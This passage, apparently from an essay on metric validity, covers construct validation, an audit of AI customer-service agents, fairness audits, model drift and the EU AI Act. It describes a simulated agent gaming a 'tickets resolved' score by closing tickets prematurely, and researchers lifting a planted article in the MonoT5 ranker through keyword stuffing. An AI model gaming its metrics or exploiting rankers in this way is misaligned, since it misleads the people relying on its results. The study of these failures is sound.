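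It's also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that a developer's own use of AI raised output by 46 percent, and some of their other methods give lower figures. The company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. The gain in its older code was only about 12 percent and not statistically significant.

Spending on the main tool reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request, which is not much compared with engineers' pay. If the extra changes are even moderately useful, that is a bargain. To find out whether they are, the company would need to track some of them for longer, for instance by checking how many customers use the new features and how often the unreviewed code causes an outage.

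### When a score is better than no score

Without scores, pay and promotion depend on managers' impressions, and managers have favourites. A salesperson whom the boss dislikes can point to a sales figure. That protection is valuable, but it depends on the employee being able to check the number, which the Houston teachers couldn't do. Scores also let employers discover their own mistakes. Gong and colleagues needed the company's records of what each salesperson sold to find that the higher quota was hurting sales.

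Scores can also get people to try something new. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg quotes, says most people won't change how they work without an incentive. They are like the worker who spends one hour on a and seven on b, for whom a push toward the counted task helps. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for Google's DORA research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) accepts that leaderboards can overcome reluctance and identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues. But Conaway thinks the drawbacks outweigh these benefits, and mentions reports of developers hiding their best prompts from one another to stay ahead. DORA advises measuring teams or uses of AI rather than scoring individuals.

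Shopify, an e-commerce company, seems to have managed a leaderboard better than most. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are spending the money on, which would make pointless use embarrassing. The company also cuts off a user's access when their spending spikes, and it renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. This is Shopify's own account of its success, but talking to the top spenders takes little effort and would probably have exposed much of the waste at Meta.

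According to the Miami Herald, Amazon has replaced KiroRank with "normalized deployments", which is closer to the result because it counts AI-assisted code that ships. An engineer can't raise that number by leaving an agent running on pointless tasks. They could still raise it by splitting one change into five, so Amazon should check the size of the changes, as He and colleagues did.

A temporary target may be enough to get people to try a tool. An analyst quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, distinguishes between whether employees use AI at all and how many tokens they use per quarter. The Chinese company's figures support that distinction. Of its employees, 31.2 percent first tried the assistant in April, 9.1 percent in May and about 4 percent in June. By summer the quota was bringing in few new users, but everyone else still had to find 200 questions to ask every month.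 The company could have asked each employee to use the assistant for a few real tasks in April and then gone back to counting sales.

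## How to test whether a metric measures what it claims

The company with the 200-query quota could have checked at the start whether employees who submitted more queries got more work done. Psychologists worked out how to run such checks in the 1950s, for tests of qualities nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

### Validating a test without a right answer

An employer can check whether a wooden block puzzle identifies good workers by giving it to applicants, hiring them and comparing their scores with their later output. A test for anxiety can't be checked this way because there is no such outcome to compare it with. A psychiatrist's rating is another imperfect measure, and may be no better than the test.

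To find out whether a test measures anxiety, researchers can write down what else should be true if it does and then check, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Students with high scores should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as tense. Their scores should have little to do with social class or career plans, because otherwise the test might be measuring academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called these expected relationships a nomological network. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the researcher needs new data to find out which.

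An imperfect standard can be enough to start with. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and replaced it as the standard.

Cronbach and Meehl also objected to calling a whole test valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They preferred to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a problem that requires creativity, at least 36 percent is probably relevant. Creativity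 therefore accounts for between 36 and 84 percent of the reliable variation.

### Agreement between different methods

Two scores can agree just because the same people or the same kind of test produced them. Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske suggested a way to detect this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between very different ones. They recommend measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. For example, two measures of courtesy should agree with each other more than a measure of courtesy agrees with a measure of honesty.

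Real tests often failed this check. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits:

| Trait | Correlation between classmates' ratings and the word test | Highest correlation with another trait in this table, both rated by classmates |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Honesty | 0.12 | 0.78 |
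| Poise | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| School drive | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The children probably had one general opinion of each classmate and used it for every rating. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest and hard-working. The same mistake could happen with a model judge that scores answers for accuracy, helpfulness and safety, if all three scores mostly reflect one overall judgment of the answer.

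A test can also fail because it agrees too well with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness. The test therefore provided no good evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

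### Messick's two kinds of invalidity

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, writes that scores can be invalid because a test leaves out part of the construct or because something irrelevant affects the scores. Irrelevant factors can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam uses difficult English, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. SWE-bench Verified was too hard because its tests required function names that the task description never mentioned, and too easy for some models because they remembered the answers.

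Messick also argued that validation should cover the consequences of using a score. He treated harm as a measurement problem if a group does badly because the exam's English is too difficult, but as a social policy problem if the score is accurate.

### From psychology to AI

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to algorithmic fairness. They ask developers to write down a measurement model, which states how the construct relates to what gets recorded. Even height needs one:

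recorded height = true height + error

Someone who measures a person's height many times with a ruler can expect the errors to average out. The errors in heights on dating websites don't average out, because men exaggerate theirs more often and by more than women do. Collecting more profiles would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong height difference between men and women. Similarly, the "value-added" scores that Houston used assume that changes in pupils' test results fully capture how effective a teacher is. Writing that assumption down lets other people test it.

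*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim someone wants to base on a score. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. GPQA, for example, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model can answer such questions, a developer mainly has to show that GPQA covers the subjects properly and that the result holds for new questions. To claim that the model has a general ability to reason, the developer also has to show that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and doesn't mostly reflect something else, such as memory.

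This approach lets people keep an imperfect benchmark and make a smaller claim. It helps less with the biggest claims because, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet built an explicit nomological network for AI systems' abilities.

### Nine steps for a metric audit

Together with the substitution test, these ideas give an auditor a procedure:

1. State the claim that the score has to support and the decision that depends on it.
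2. Check the content for anything important that the score leaves out and anything irrelevant that affects it.
3. Measure reliability by scoring the same thing twice.
4. Compare the score with independent measures of the same construct and of rival constructs.
5. Test whether the score predicts the real outcome.
6. Repeat the comparisons for each group of people the decision affects.
7. Change only the metric and see whether the verdict changes.
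8. Optimise hard against the metric and see what breaks.
9. Check the consequences after people start using the score.

Someone who knows the work can complete the first two steps in about an afternoon, and these steps are sometimes enough to reject a metric.

### Auditing "tickets resolved"

Suppose a retailer has 200 AI customer-service agents, one for each range of products. Every request for help becomes a ticket, which counts as resolved when the agent closes it. The retailer ranks the agents by the percentage of tickets they resolve, and plans to copy the settings of the top ten to all the others. To justify this, it must show that agents who resolve a higher percentage of tickets are better at solving customers' problems.

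The number of closed tickets already looks like a doubtful measure of an agent's performance. The agent decides when to close a ticket, so a customer who gives up in frustration counts as a success. An agent can also get credit three times by splitting one problem into three tickets. Some agents are mostly assigned password resets, while others get disputed bills.

To measure reliability, the retailer reruns each agent on a stored week of tickets, with a program simulating the customers. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.95, which is excellent. As an independent measure, staff phone a random sample of customers two weeks later and ask whether their problem has gone away. Confirmed solutions correlate with tickets resolved at only 0.35. Other staff rate how easy each agent's tickets were, and ease correlates with tickets resolved at 0.80.

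The score is reliable because each agent's tickets are about equally easy in both runs. An agent that handles password resets, for example, gets easy tickets and scores well both times. Squaring the correlations, as Cronbach and Meehl suggest, implies that at least 64 percent of the variation in scores is unrelated to skill and perhaps 12 percent is related to it, so skill accounts for between 12 and 36 percent.

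Even the 12 percent may be too generous, because easy problems are also more likely to stay solved. Suppose ease and confirmed solutions correlate at 0.40. A standard formula gives the correlation between tickets resolved and confirmed solutions among agents whose tickets are equally easy:

(0.35 − 0.80 × 0.40) / √[(1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.40²)] = 0.05

The ranking then gives almost no information about which agents are better at the same work. Noise in the phone survey can't explain this. If the survey's reliability were 0.70, correcting for noise in both measures would raise the original correlation only from 0.35 to 0.35 / √(0.95 × 0.70), or 0.43.

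The next step is to see whether the score predicts something the retailer cares about, such as the share of customers who cancel their accounts over the next three months. If the correlation is −0.08, high-scoring agents lose slightly fewer customers, but the difference is too small to be useful.

The retailer then looks at customers who write in a second language. Agents close 70 percent of tickets from this group, the same as for everyone else, but only 30 percent of the group confirm a solution, compared with 50 percent of other customers. People who find it hard to explain a problem may stop replying sooner, and the agent then closes the ticket.

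For the substitution test, staff phone every customer of two agents, each of which received 100 tickets:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tickets received | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 |
| Tickets resolved | 80 | 59 |
| Confirmed solutions, easy tickets | 56 | 17 |
| Confirmed solutions, hard tickets | 4 | 36 |
| Confirmed solutions, total | 60 | 53 |
| Expected total with 50 easy and 50 hard tickets | 45 | 65 |

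Agent A still leads when the retailer counts confirmed solutions instead of tickets resolved. Agent B takes the lead only when the retailer also gives both agents the same mix of work. An auditor who made only the first change would have concluded that the original ranking was right.

Next, the retailer tells a copy of one agent to resolve as many tickets as it can. Its score rises from 70 to 95, but confirmed solutions fall from 50 to 40, and the transcripts show it closing tickets after a single reply. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for tests given to people. If coaching raises a pupil's test score, it is evidence for the test's validity when the pupil's schoolwork also improves and evidence against it when only the score does.

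The retailer could repair the metric by counting each problem once, however many tickets it generates, and counting it as solved only if the customer confirms this by phone. It would also compare agents on the same mix of easy and hard problems and report the results for second-language customers separately. Suppose the new score correlates at 0.10 with ticket ease and at 0.65 with experts' ratings of the transcripts. Suppose also that repeat runs correlate at only 0.80, because each run depends on a sample of phone calls. The new metric is then less reliable than the old one but much more valid. If sampling causes all the noise, doubling the number of calls would raise its reliability to (2 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.80), or 0.89.

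The retailer must validate the new score on fresh data, as Cronbach and Meehl insist for any new way of scoring an old test. It should also repeat the optimisation, in case an agent learns to beg customers to say yes. Once the score is in use, staff should watch for agents that pass hard problems to human colleagues, which would improve the agents' results without helping anyone.

### Do search metrics track users' experience?

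Search engines have gone through many of these checks. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) bring together earlier experiments and their own experience at Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing. The paper reports no new experiments, and the evidence it collects is mixed.

One failure of content occurred in the early web-search rounds of TREC, a long-running research competition. Several teams tested whether links between pages improved results and concluded that they were at best no help. Links are extremely useful for web search, but the competition's tasks and definition of a relevant page didn't represent how people used the web.

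Whether a metric predicts users' experience depends partly on which aspect of it researchers measure. Laboratory studies have generally found that standard search metrics correlate well with users' own assessments. But one study found that a common metric, mean average precision, didn't correlate with how long people spent on a task or how many relevant documents they found.

Reliability can also depend on what the analyst counts. In Bing's tests, which show two versions of its search engine to different users, the results differed by 20 percent depending on whether staff grouped the data by interaction, session or person. Thomas and colleagues give this figure without the underlying data, so outsiders can't tell how typical it is.

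Engineers' most practical method is controlled degradation. They deliberately make a product worse, for instance by weakening its spelling correction or removing sources from an AI-written answer, and check whether the metric falls. If the metric rates the intact version higher in 85 of 100 pairs, it scores 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. By varying the damage, engineers can also find the smallest fault that the metric detects. This is much faster than waiting for customers to leave, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of, so a metric could detect broken spelling correction every time and still reward confident false answers.

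At TREC in 2024, two researchers submitted a system that ordered its results by the output of UMBRELA, a grading tool that runs on a language model. They knew UMBRELA would help assess the entries, so this was close to optimising against the metric. The system scored well, but a high score from UMBRELA was now poor evidence that its results were good, though it didn't prove they were bad.

Perfect agreement with human judges isn't a realistic goal. When judges saw two nearly identical documents for the same search, they gave the same verdict only 76 to 85 percent of the time. Agreement between two measures can also be misleading. Clicks and a relevance score might agree because both respond to search words in a page's title, even if the page is useless.

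### Measures of AI ethics

Many measures of ethical AI have had less testing than this. In *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched computing research, mostly from 2017 to 2023, for ways to measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They found 791 measures in 257 papers and recorded what each one measured, which part of the system it examined and what kind of harm it related to.

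About 90 percent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most assessed the model or its output, and only a quarter assessed how people interact with the output. Only 26.9 percent had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate.

None of the papers traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users had experienced. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It doesn't measure who reads the completions or what effect they have. A researcher could test the connection by having people use models with different HONEST scores and later asking them about their experience.

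The missing evidence shows only that nobody has done the fifth step of the audit; the measures may still be valid. The review leaves out unpublished measures that companies use, and its categories depend on the researchers' judgement. Psychology hasn't solved this problem either, despite having had much longer. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

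### When people disagree about the construct

Some people will object that nobody can validate a measure of fairness, because there is no agreed standard of fairness to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl partly agree. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince the first that a test of aggressiveness works and the second that it doesn't.

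Jacobs and Wallach argue that most disputes about fairness formulas are disputes about values, and that people should argue about those values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics. An audit can't settle such a dispute, but it can show that a metric fails by its supporters' own standards. For example, ProPublica and Northpointe defined fairness in risk scores differently, but biased arrest records would undermine both sides' figures.

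Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, offer a way to make the disagreement more precise. They ask anyone who proposes a fairness metric to specify the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that shouldn't affect it, such as race, and the factors that can justify a difference. People who are alike in the factors that can justify a difference should then have the same chances of harm or benefit, whatever their race. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica compared defendants with the same rearrest outcome, while Northpointe compared defendants with the same rating. Truong and colleagues don't say who is right, but a court could discuss which comparison to use without knowing any statistics.

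### Validating metrics while models keep changing

Much of the work of validation concerns the metric, so a company can reuse it for the next model. This saves time for companies that release new models every few months and worry that validation takes too long. Repeat runs, controlled degradations and the substitution test can often be quick. Testing whether the metric predicts real outcomes is slower, because a company must wait three months to see which customers leave in that time.

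Until a score has been validated, Cronbach and Meehl advise treating it as a source of suggestions and not basing final decisions on it. A company could use a new benchmark to choose three models for a trial, then choose among them based on the trial results.

Evidence that a metric works can also become outdated. Thomas and colleagues warn that this happens to examples graded by real users as AI systems accept longer requests and give different kinds of answers. A more capable model may also find a way to raise its score that earlier models missed. A company with time to repeat only one step for each new model should probably repeat the optimisation.

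### Are consequences part of validity?

Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, rejects Messick's attempt to include consequences in validity. Cizek argues that what a score means and whether to use it are separate questions that need different evidence. A biology exam might measure knowledge of biology well, but that doesn't determine whether pupils who fail it should be denied a diploma. If the exam caused more pupils to leave school early, it could still be an accurate measure of their knowledge of biology.

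Cizek allows for rare exceptions, including an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work quickly. Their higher failure rate suggested that the test measured arm length as well as packing speed.

Messick and Cizek both want someone to examine a metric's consequences, and disagree mainly about whether to call that part of validity. Separating validity from consequences still helps in choosing a remedy. If the retailer dismisses its human staff because the repaired metric correctly shows that the AI agents do better work, the lost jobs are not evidence against the metric. If customers with hard problems wait longer because agents avoid them to protect their scores, the metric is at fault. The retailer is responsible for both harms, but a better metric would prevent only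 the second.

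## Who audits metrics, and what their audits miss

An auditor who follows all nine steps can still reach the wrong answer, because an audit is itself a measuring instrument. When it finds no gap between two groups, there may be no gap, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place, or one group may have had too few people to detect a gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the printed result looks the same in all three cases.

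### Planting faults to test an audit

With real hospital data, nobody can be sure what an audit should have found. Roy and colleagues therefore simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and introduced disparities whose cause they knew. In some runs, they inflated certain inputs for a disadvantaged group so that the model misjudged that group's risk. In others, they flipped about 40 percent of uninsured patients' labels, as very poor record-keeping might.

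Their audit tries to tell a faulty model from faulty labels. It changes the inputs that seem likely to carry the bias and measures how far the predictions move. It also measures how much the predictions disagree with the labels in the affected group. It then compares both results with a matching run that has no planted fault. Roy and colleagues first tested it under ideal conditions, then broke its assumptions:

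| Planted fault | Audit blamed the model | Audit blamed the labels | Audit found no material disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (48 runs) | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Model only (48 runs) | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels only (48 runs) | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Model and labels together (48 runs) | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Model only, but the audit checked the wrong inputs (48 runs) | 0 | 12 | 36 |

When both faults were present, the audit could identify only one, but it always reported a problem, which would have prompted an investigation. In the 48 runs where it checked the wrong inputs, it never found the model's fault. It gave the model a clean result in 36 of them and would have led the hospital to correct its records in the other 12. The output included no warning that the audit had failed.

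The audit also includes an alarm for gaps that grow after a model goes into use. Starting partway through each of 48 runs, Roy and colleagues made the model miss more and more cases in the disadvantaged group. At its middle setting, the alarm caught 40 of the 48 changes and raised 27 false alarms. False alarms waste time but are visible, whereas the model appeared to be working normally after the eight missed changes. All the false alarms came from one of three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight misses came from another. A hospital therefore can't assume that an alarm tuned on other patients will work for its own.

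Roy and colleagues created both the simulated patients and the audit, so these figures don't predict how often audits fail in real hospitals. But the method is easy to copy. Before trusting an audit that finds no gap, a hospital could plant one in a copy of its data and check whether the audit detects it.

### How many people an audit needs

The chance that an audit detects a gap of a given size, if the gap exists, is its statistical power. Suppose a model detects a disease in 80 percent of ill patients in one group and 75 percent in another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of ill patients in each group must be about

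n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, d is the gap between them, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,090. Only patients who have the disease count toward a detection rate, so if one patient in ten has it, each group needs about 10,900 people. If the group with the 0.80 rate is very large, its rate is known almost exactly, but the other group still needs about 590 ill patients, or 5,900 people.

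Few audits include enough patients to reliably detect a gap between groups. With 100 ill patients in each group, the power is about 14 percent, so roughly six audits in seven would miss the gap. Roy and colleagues estimate that their own audit needs about 8,000 patients per group to detect a five-point gap. Their simulation gives only 73 percent power at that size, so the number needed is probably closer to 10,000. None of the 78 groups in their test data had 8,000 patients, and the median group had 308.

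Their results for age show how this can mislead. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, yet it wasn't statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 ill patients, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. If the audit printed that limit beside each result, as Roy and colleagues recommend, readers would be unlikely to conclude that the model treated all ages alike.

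A small hospital could pool several years of patients to reach the necessary numbers. By then, however, the vendor may have changed the model.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

An audit describes only the version the auditor tested. After an update, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases to see whether the gap between groups has grown, but *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) reports that even this comparison can be biased.

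In one example, the old model detects 50 percent of cases in both groups, and the new one detects 50 percent in one group and 55 percent in the other, so the true gap has grown by 5 points. The auditor has 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, so by chance the old model will usually appear to do slightly better in one of them. Because the auditor records the size of the gap but not its direction, these chance differences don't cancel out, and they average about 2 points. The new model's gap is large enough that chance hardly inflates it. The auditor therefore subtracts about 2 points too many and, on average, finds an increase of about 3 points instead of 5.

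Repeating the comparison over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but leaves it centred on 3. In 2,000 simulated audits of this kind, a common type of 95 percent interval contained the true increase only 12 percent of the time. It still correctly showed an increase in 58 percent of the audits, so an interval can show the correct direction of a change even when it misses the size.

The choice of interval also affects how often an audit reaches a conclusion. Ceross and Zhu simulated another 2,000 audits and analysed each with two standard methods, which gave intervals of the same width in different positions. An audit counted as conclusive if its interval placed the change clearly above, below or within a margin of half a percentage point:

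| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile interval | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic interval | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The second method reached a conclusion five times as often as the first, so a client paying for answers would probably prefer it. But about 10 percent of its conclusions were wrong, compared with under 4 percent for the first. In 13 audits it wrongly showed that the gap had shrunk, which could persuade an organisation to stop investigating. The second method did better in some other settings, so an auditor should choose the method and decide what size of change matters before seeing the results.

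Ceross and Zhu also give an example from US Census employment data in which the result depends on how the auditor weights the records. Updating the model narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when records were weighted by the number of people they represent. The false positive rate for Black people rose either way, so an auditor who counted records equally could truthfully report a smaller disparity even though the model had become worse for that group.

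### Models that change without notice

Organisations that rent a language model may not know when it has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers act as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison used the same pitch and varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that, for a total of 248,400 decisions.

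In every run, the models gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from three less prestigious universities. Facchini doesn't claim that this is unfair, since an investor may learn something from a founder's degree. The effect was useful to track because it was large and appeared in every model.

The effect had the same direction a year later, but much else had changed. Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. Given identical prompts, its average premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a premium for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly, though no single change was significant under the strictest test. The software used in 2025 didn't record which model had answered,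 so the comparison relies partly on the code that sent the requests to identify it.

An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have missed that the bias toward elite founders in DeepSeek's newer model had mostly moved to the decision whether to invest. Among founders who got money, the elite premium fell from about €30,000 with the old model to €9,000 with the new one. But the new model funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often than others, up from 7 points with the old model.

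Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of model changes, whereas New York City's hiring law lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. In one case, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and requiring providers to identify the exact model version in every response. Providers can also change how they run a model without changing its version number, so a company would be wise to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly.

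### Who gets to check

Developers usually choose the metric. They know the data best and can retrain the model with a different label, but they also benefit from a good score. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this, because the company still chooses whom to hire. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) cites research on European audits of online platforms, which found that vague rules leave auditors a lot of discretion. Platforms then have a reason to pick the auditor with the easiest benchmarks. A client can also withhold an unwelcome result, and the institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit never released it.

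Regulators can demand records that outsiders can't get, but this power achieves little if they seldom use it. Academic researchers and journalists are freer to publish but often see only a system's outputs. For example, Facchini could show that GPT-4.1's answers had changed, but not why. Auditors rarely ask the people affected, who know what happened to them.

Rezk and colleagues held three workshops with 21 people recruited around their university campus. Participants searched Wikipedia with two ranking programs. One matches keywords, and the other, MonoT5, is a language model that sorts results by meaning. On a standard measure of how well a program puts relevant results first, the keyword program scored 0.09 for the search "famous doctor" and MonoT5 scored 1, the maximum.

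Participants agreed that MonoT5's results were better, but many noticed who appeared in them. "All dead? All men?" one group wrote. The relevance score didn't measure this, because the results can all be famous doctors and still all be dead European men. Participants also worried that seeing mostly Western sources over many searches would narrow what people know, which a score for a single search can't measure either. One participant compared filters added at the end to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants wanted to know where the articles came from and to have a way to report bad results.

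It isn't clear that experts would have missed all this. Shortly before, the organisers had shown participants a search for "chemist" that returned few women, which probably made them more alert to such problems. No expert team audited the same system for comparison, and there are already fairness metrics that count how often each group appears near the top. The workshops are better evidence that users can help decide what to measure than that they can find problems that no metric could detect.

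The last task showed what users can miss. A biography of Helen Keaney normally ranked 17th for "Tylenol", an American painkiller brand. The researchers exploited a weakness in MonoT5 by adding "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the biography's title and summary, which lifted it into the top five. Participants accepted the results at first and grew suspicious only after the organisers prompted them several times. Rezk and colleagues think MonoT5's earlier success had made them trusting. That is plausible but untested, because no group saw the manipulated results first. An assessor paid to grade each result for relevance would probably have caught the problem, but given full marks to the list of dead men.

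### What the law requires of a metric

The European Union's AI Act regulates metrics more directly than most laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The developer must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what this must contain, including what the system optimises for, how accurate it is for specific groups, signed and dated test reports, and "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics".

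These demands are useful. Under them, the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm in Obermeyer's study would have had to write down that it predicted cost. But Article 15 requires a number without evidence that it is valid, and Annex IV requires only a description. A company selling a hiring tool that matches past recruiters' decisions 90 percent of the time could declare that figure and explain that recruiters' decisions are a common measure of applicants' quality. Neither provision explicitly requires the company to check whether those recruiters were prejudiced, or whether the people they chose did the job well.

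A strict regulator might still find the problem. The documentation must state the system's expected accuracy for its intended purpose, and if that purpose is to find good employees, agreement with recruiters is weak evidence of success. The act separately requires developers to examine their training data for bias, which might also expose the problem.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the category that includes hiring, credit and welfare systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment, postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published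 only one of them, on quality management. The Spanish agency AESIA identifies the draft on accuracy and robustness as prEN 18229-2.

That draft matters because a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. If the final version covers only how to calculate accuracy, a company could correctly calculate its system's agreement with a biased label and be presumed compliant. Also requiring evidence that the label matches the purpose would fill the gap that Article 15 leaves.

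The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations reassess regularly whether their metrics are appropriate, evaluate how well their measurement process works, and involve people who didn't build the system. But it is voluntary, so a company that skips these steps breaks no rule.

### Who audits the auditor's metric?

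Each of these checks relies on another measure. Roy and colleagues tested their audit on simulated patients, and a sceptic could ask how closely those patients resemble real ones. Answering would take another comparison, which could also be questioned. No audit can end this regress, but an organisation can make it less likely that every check misses the same mistake.

Using several measures can help, but as with panels of model judges, only if they fail for different reasons. Roy and colleagues' audit checked the wrong inputs, so another 48 runs would hardly have helped. The workshop participants and the relevance score were a better combination, since the participants noticed the missing women and the score could have detected the planted biography.

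Publishing the data lets outsiders look for mistakes that the auditor has no reason to suspect. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's two-year limit because ProPublica had released its records. But outsiders still can't see information that nobody recorded. If the invented hospital had published its return visits, they could have recalculated the 84 percent accuracy, but they wouldn't have learned that the man with the infection went to a clinic.

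To learn about the clinic, somebody has to ask the patients. If a nurse phoned a random 20 of the 72 patients whom the software seemed to have correctly left off the call list, she would have a 97 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 10 who had needed urgent treatment. Waiting for complaints would be less reliable, because people who are very ill or don't speak the language well may never complain. The hospital would still have to decide what counts as harm, but it's easier to agree that losing a leg is harm than to agree on a fairness formula.

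Investigating individual cases misses harms that are visible only in comparisons. A founder from the University of Utah can report that a model offered too little money, but can't know what it would have offered a Harvard founder for the same pitch. Facchini needed thousands of otherwise identical applications to find out.
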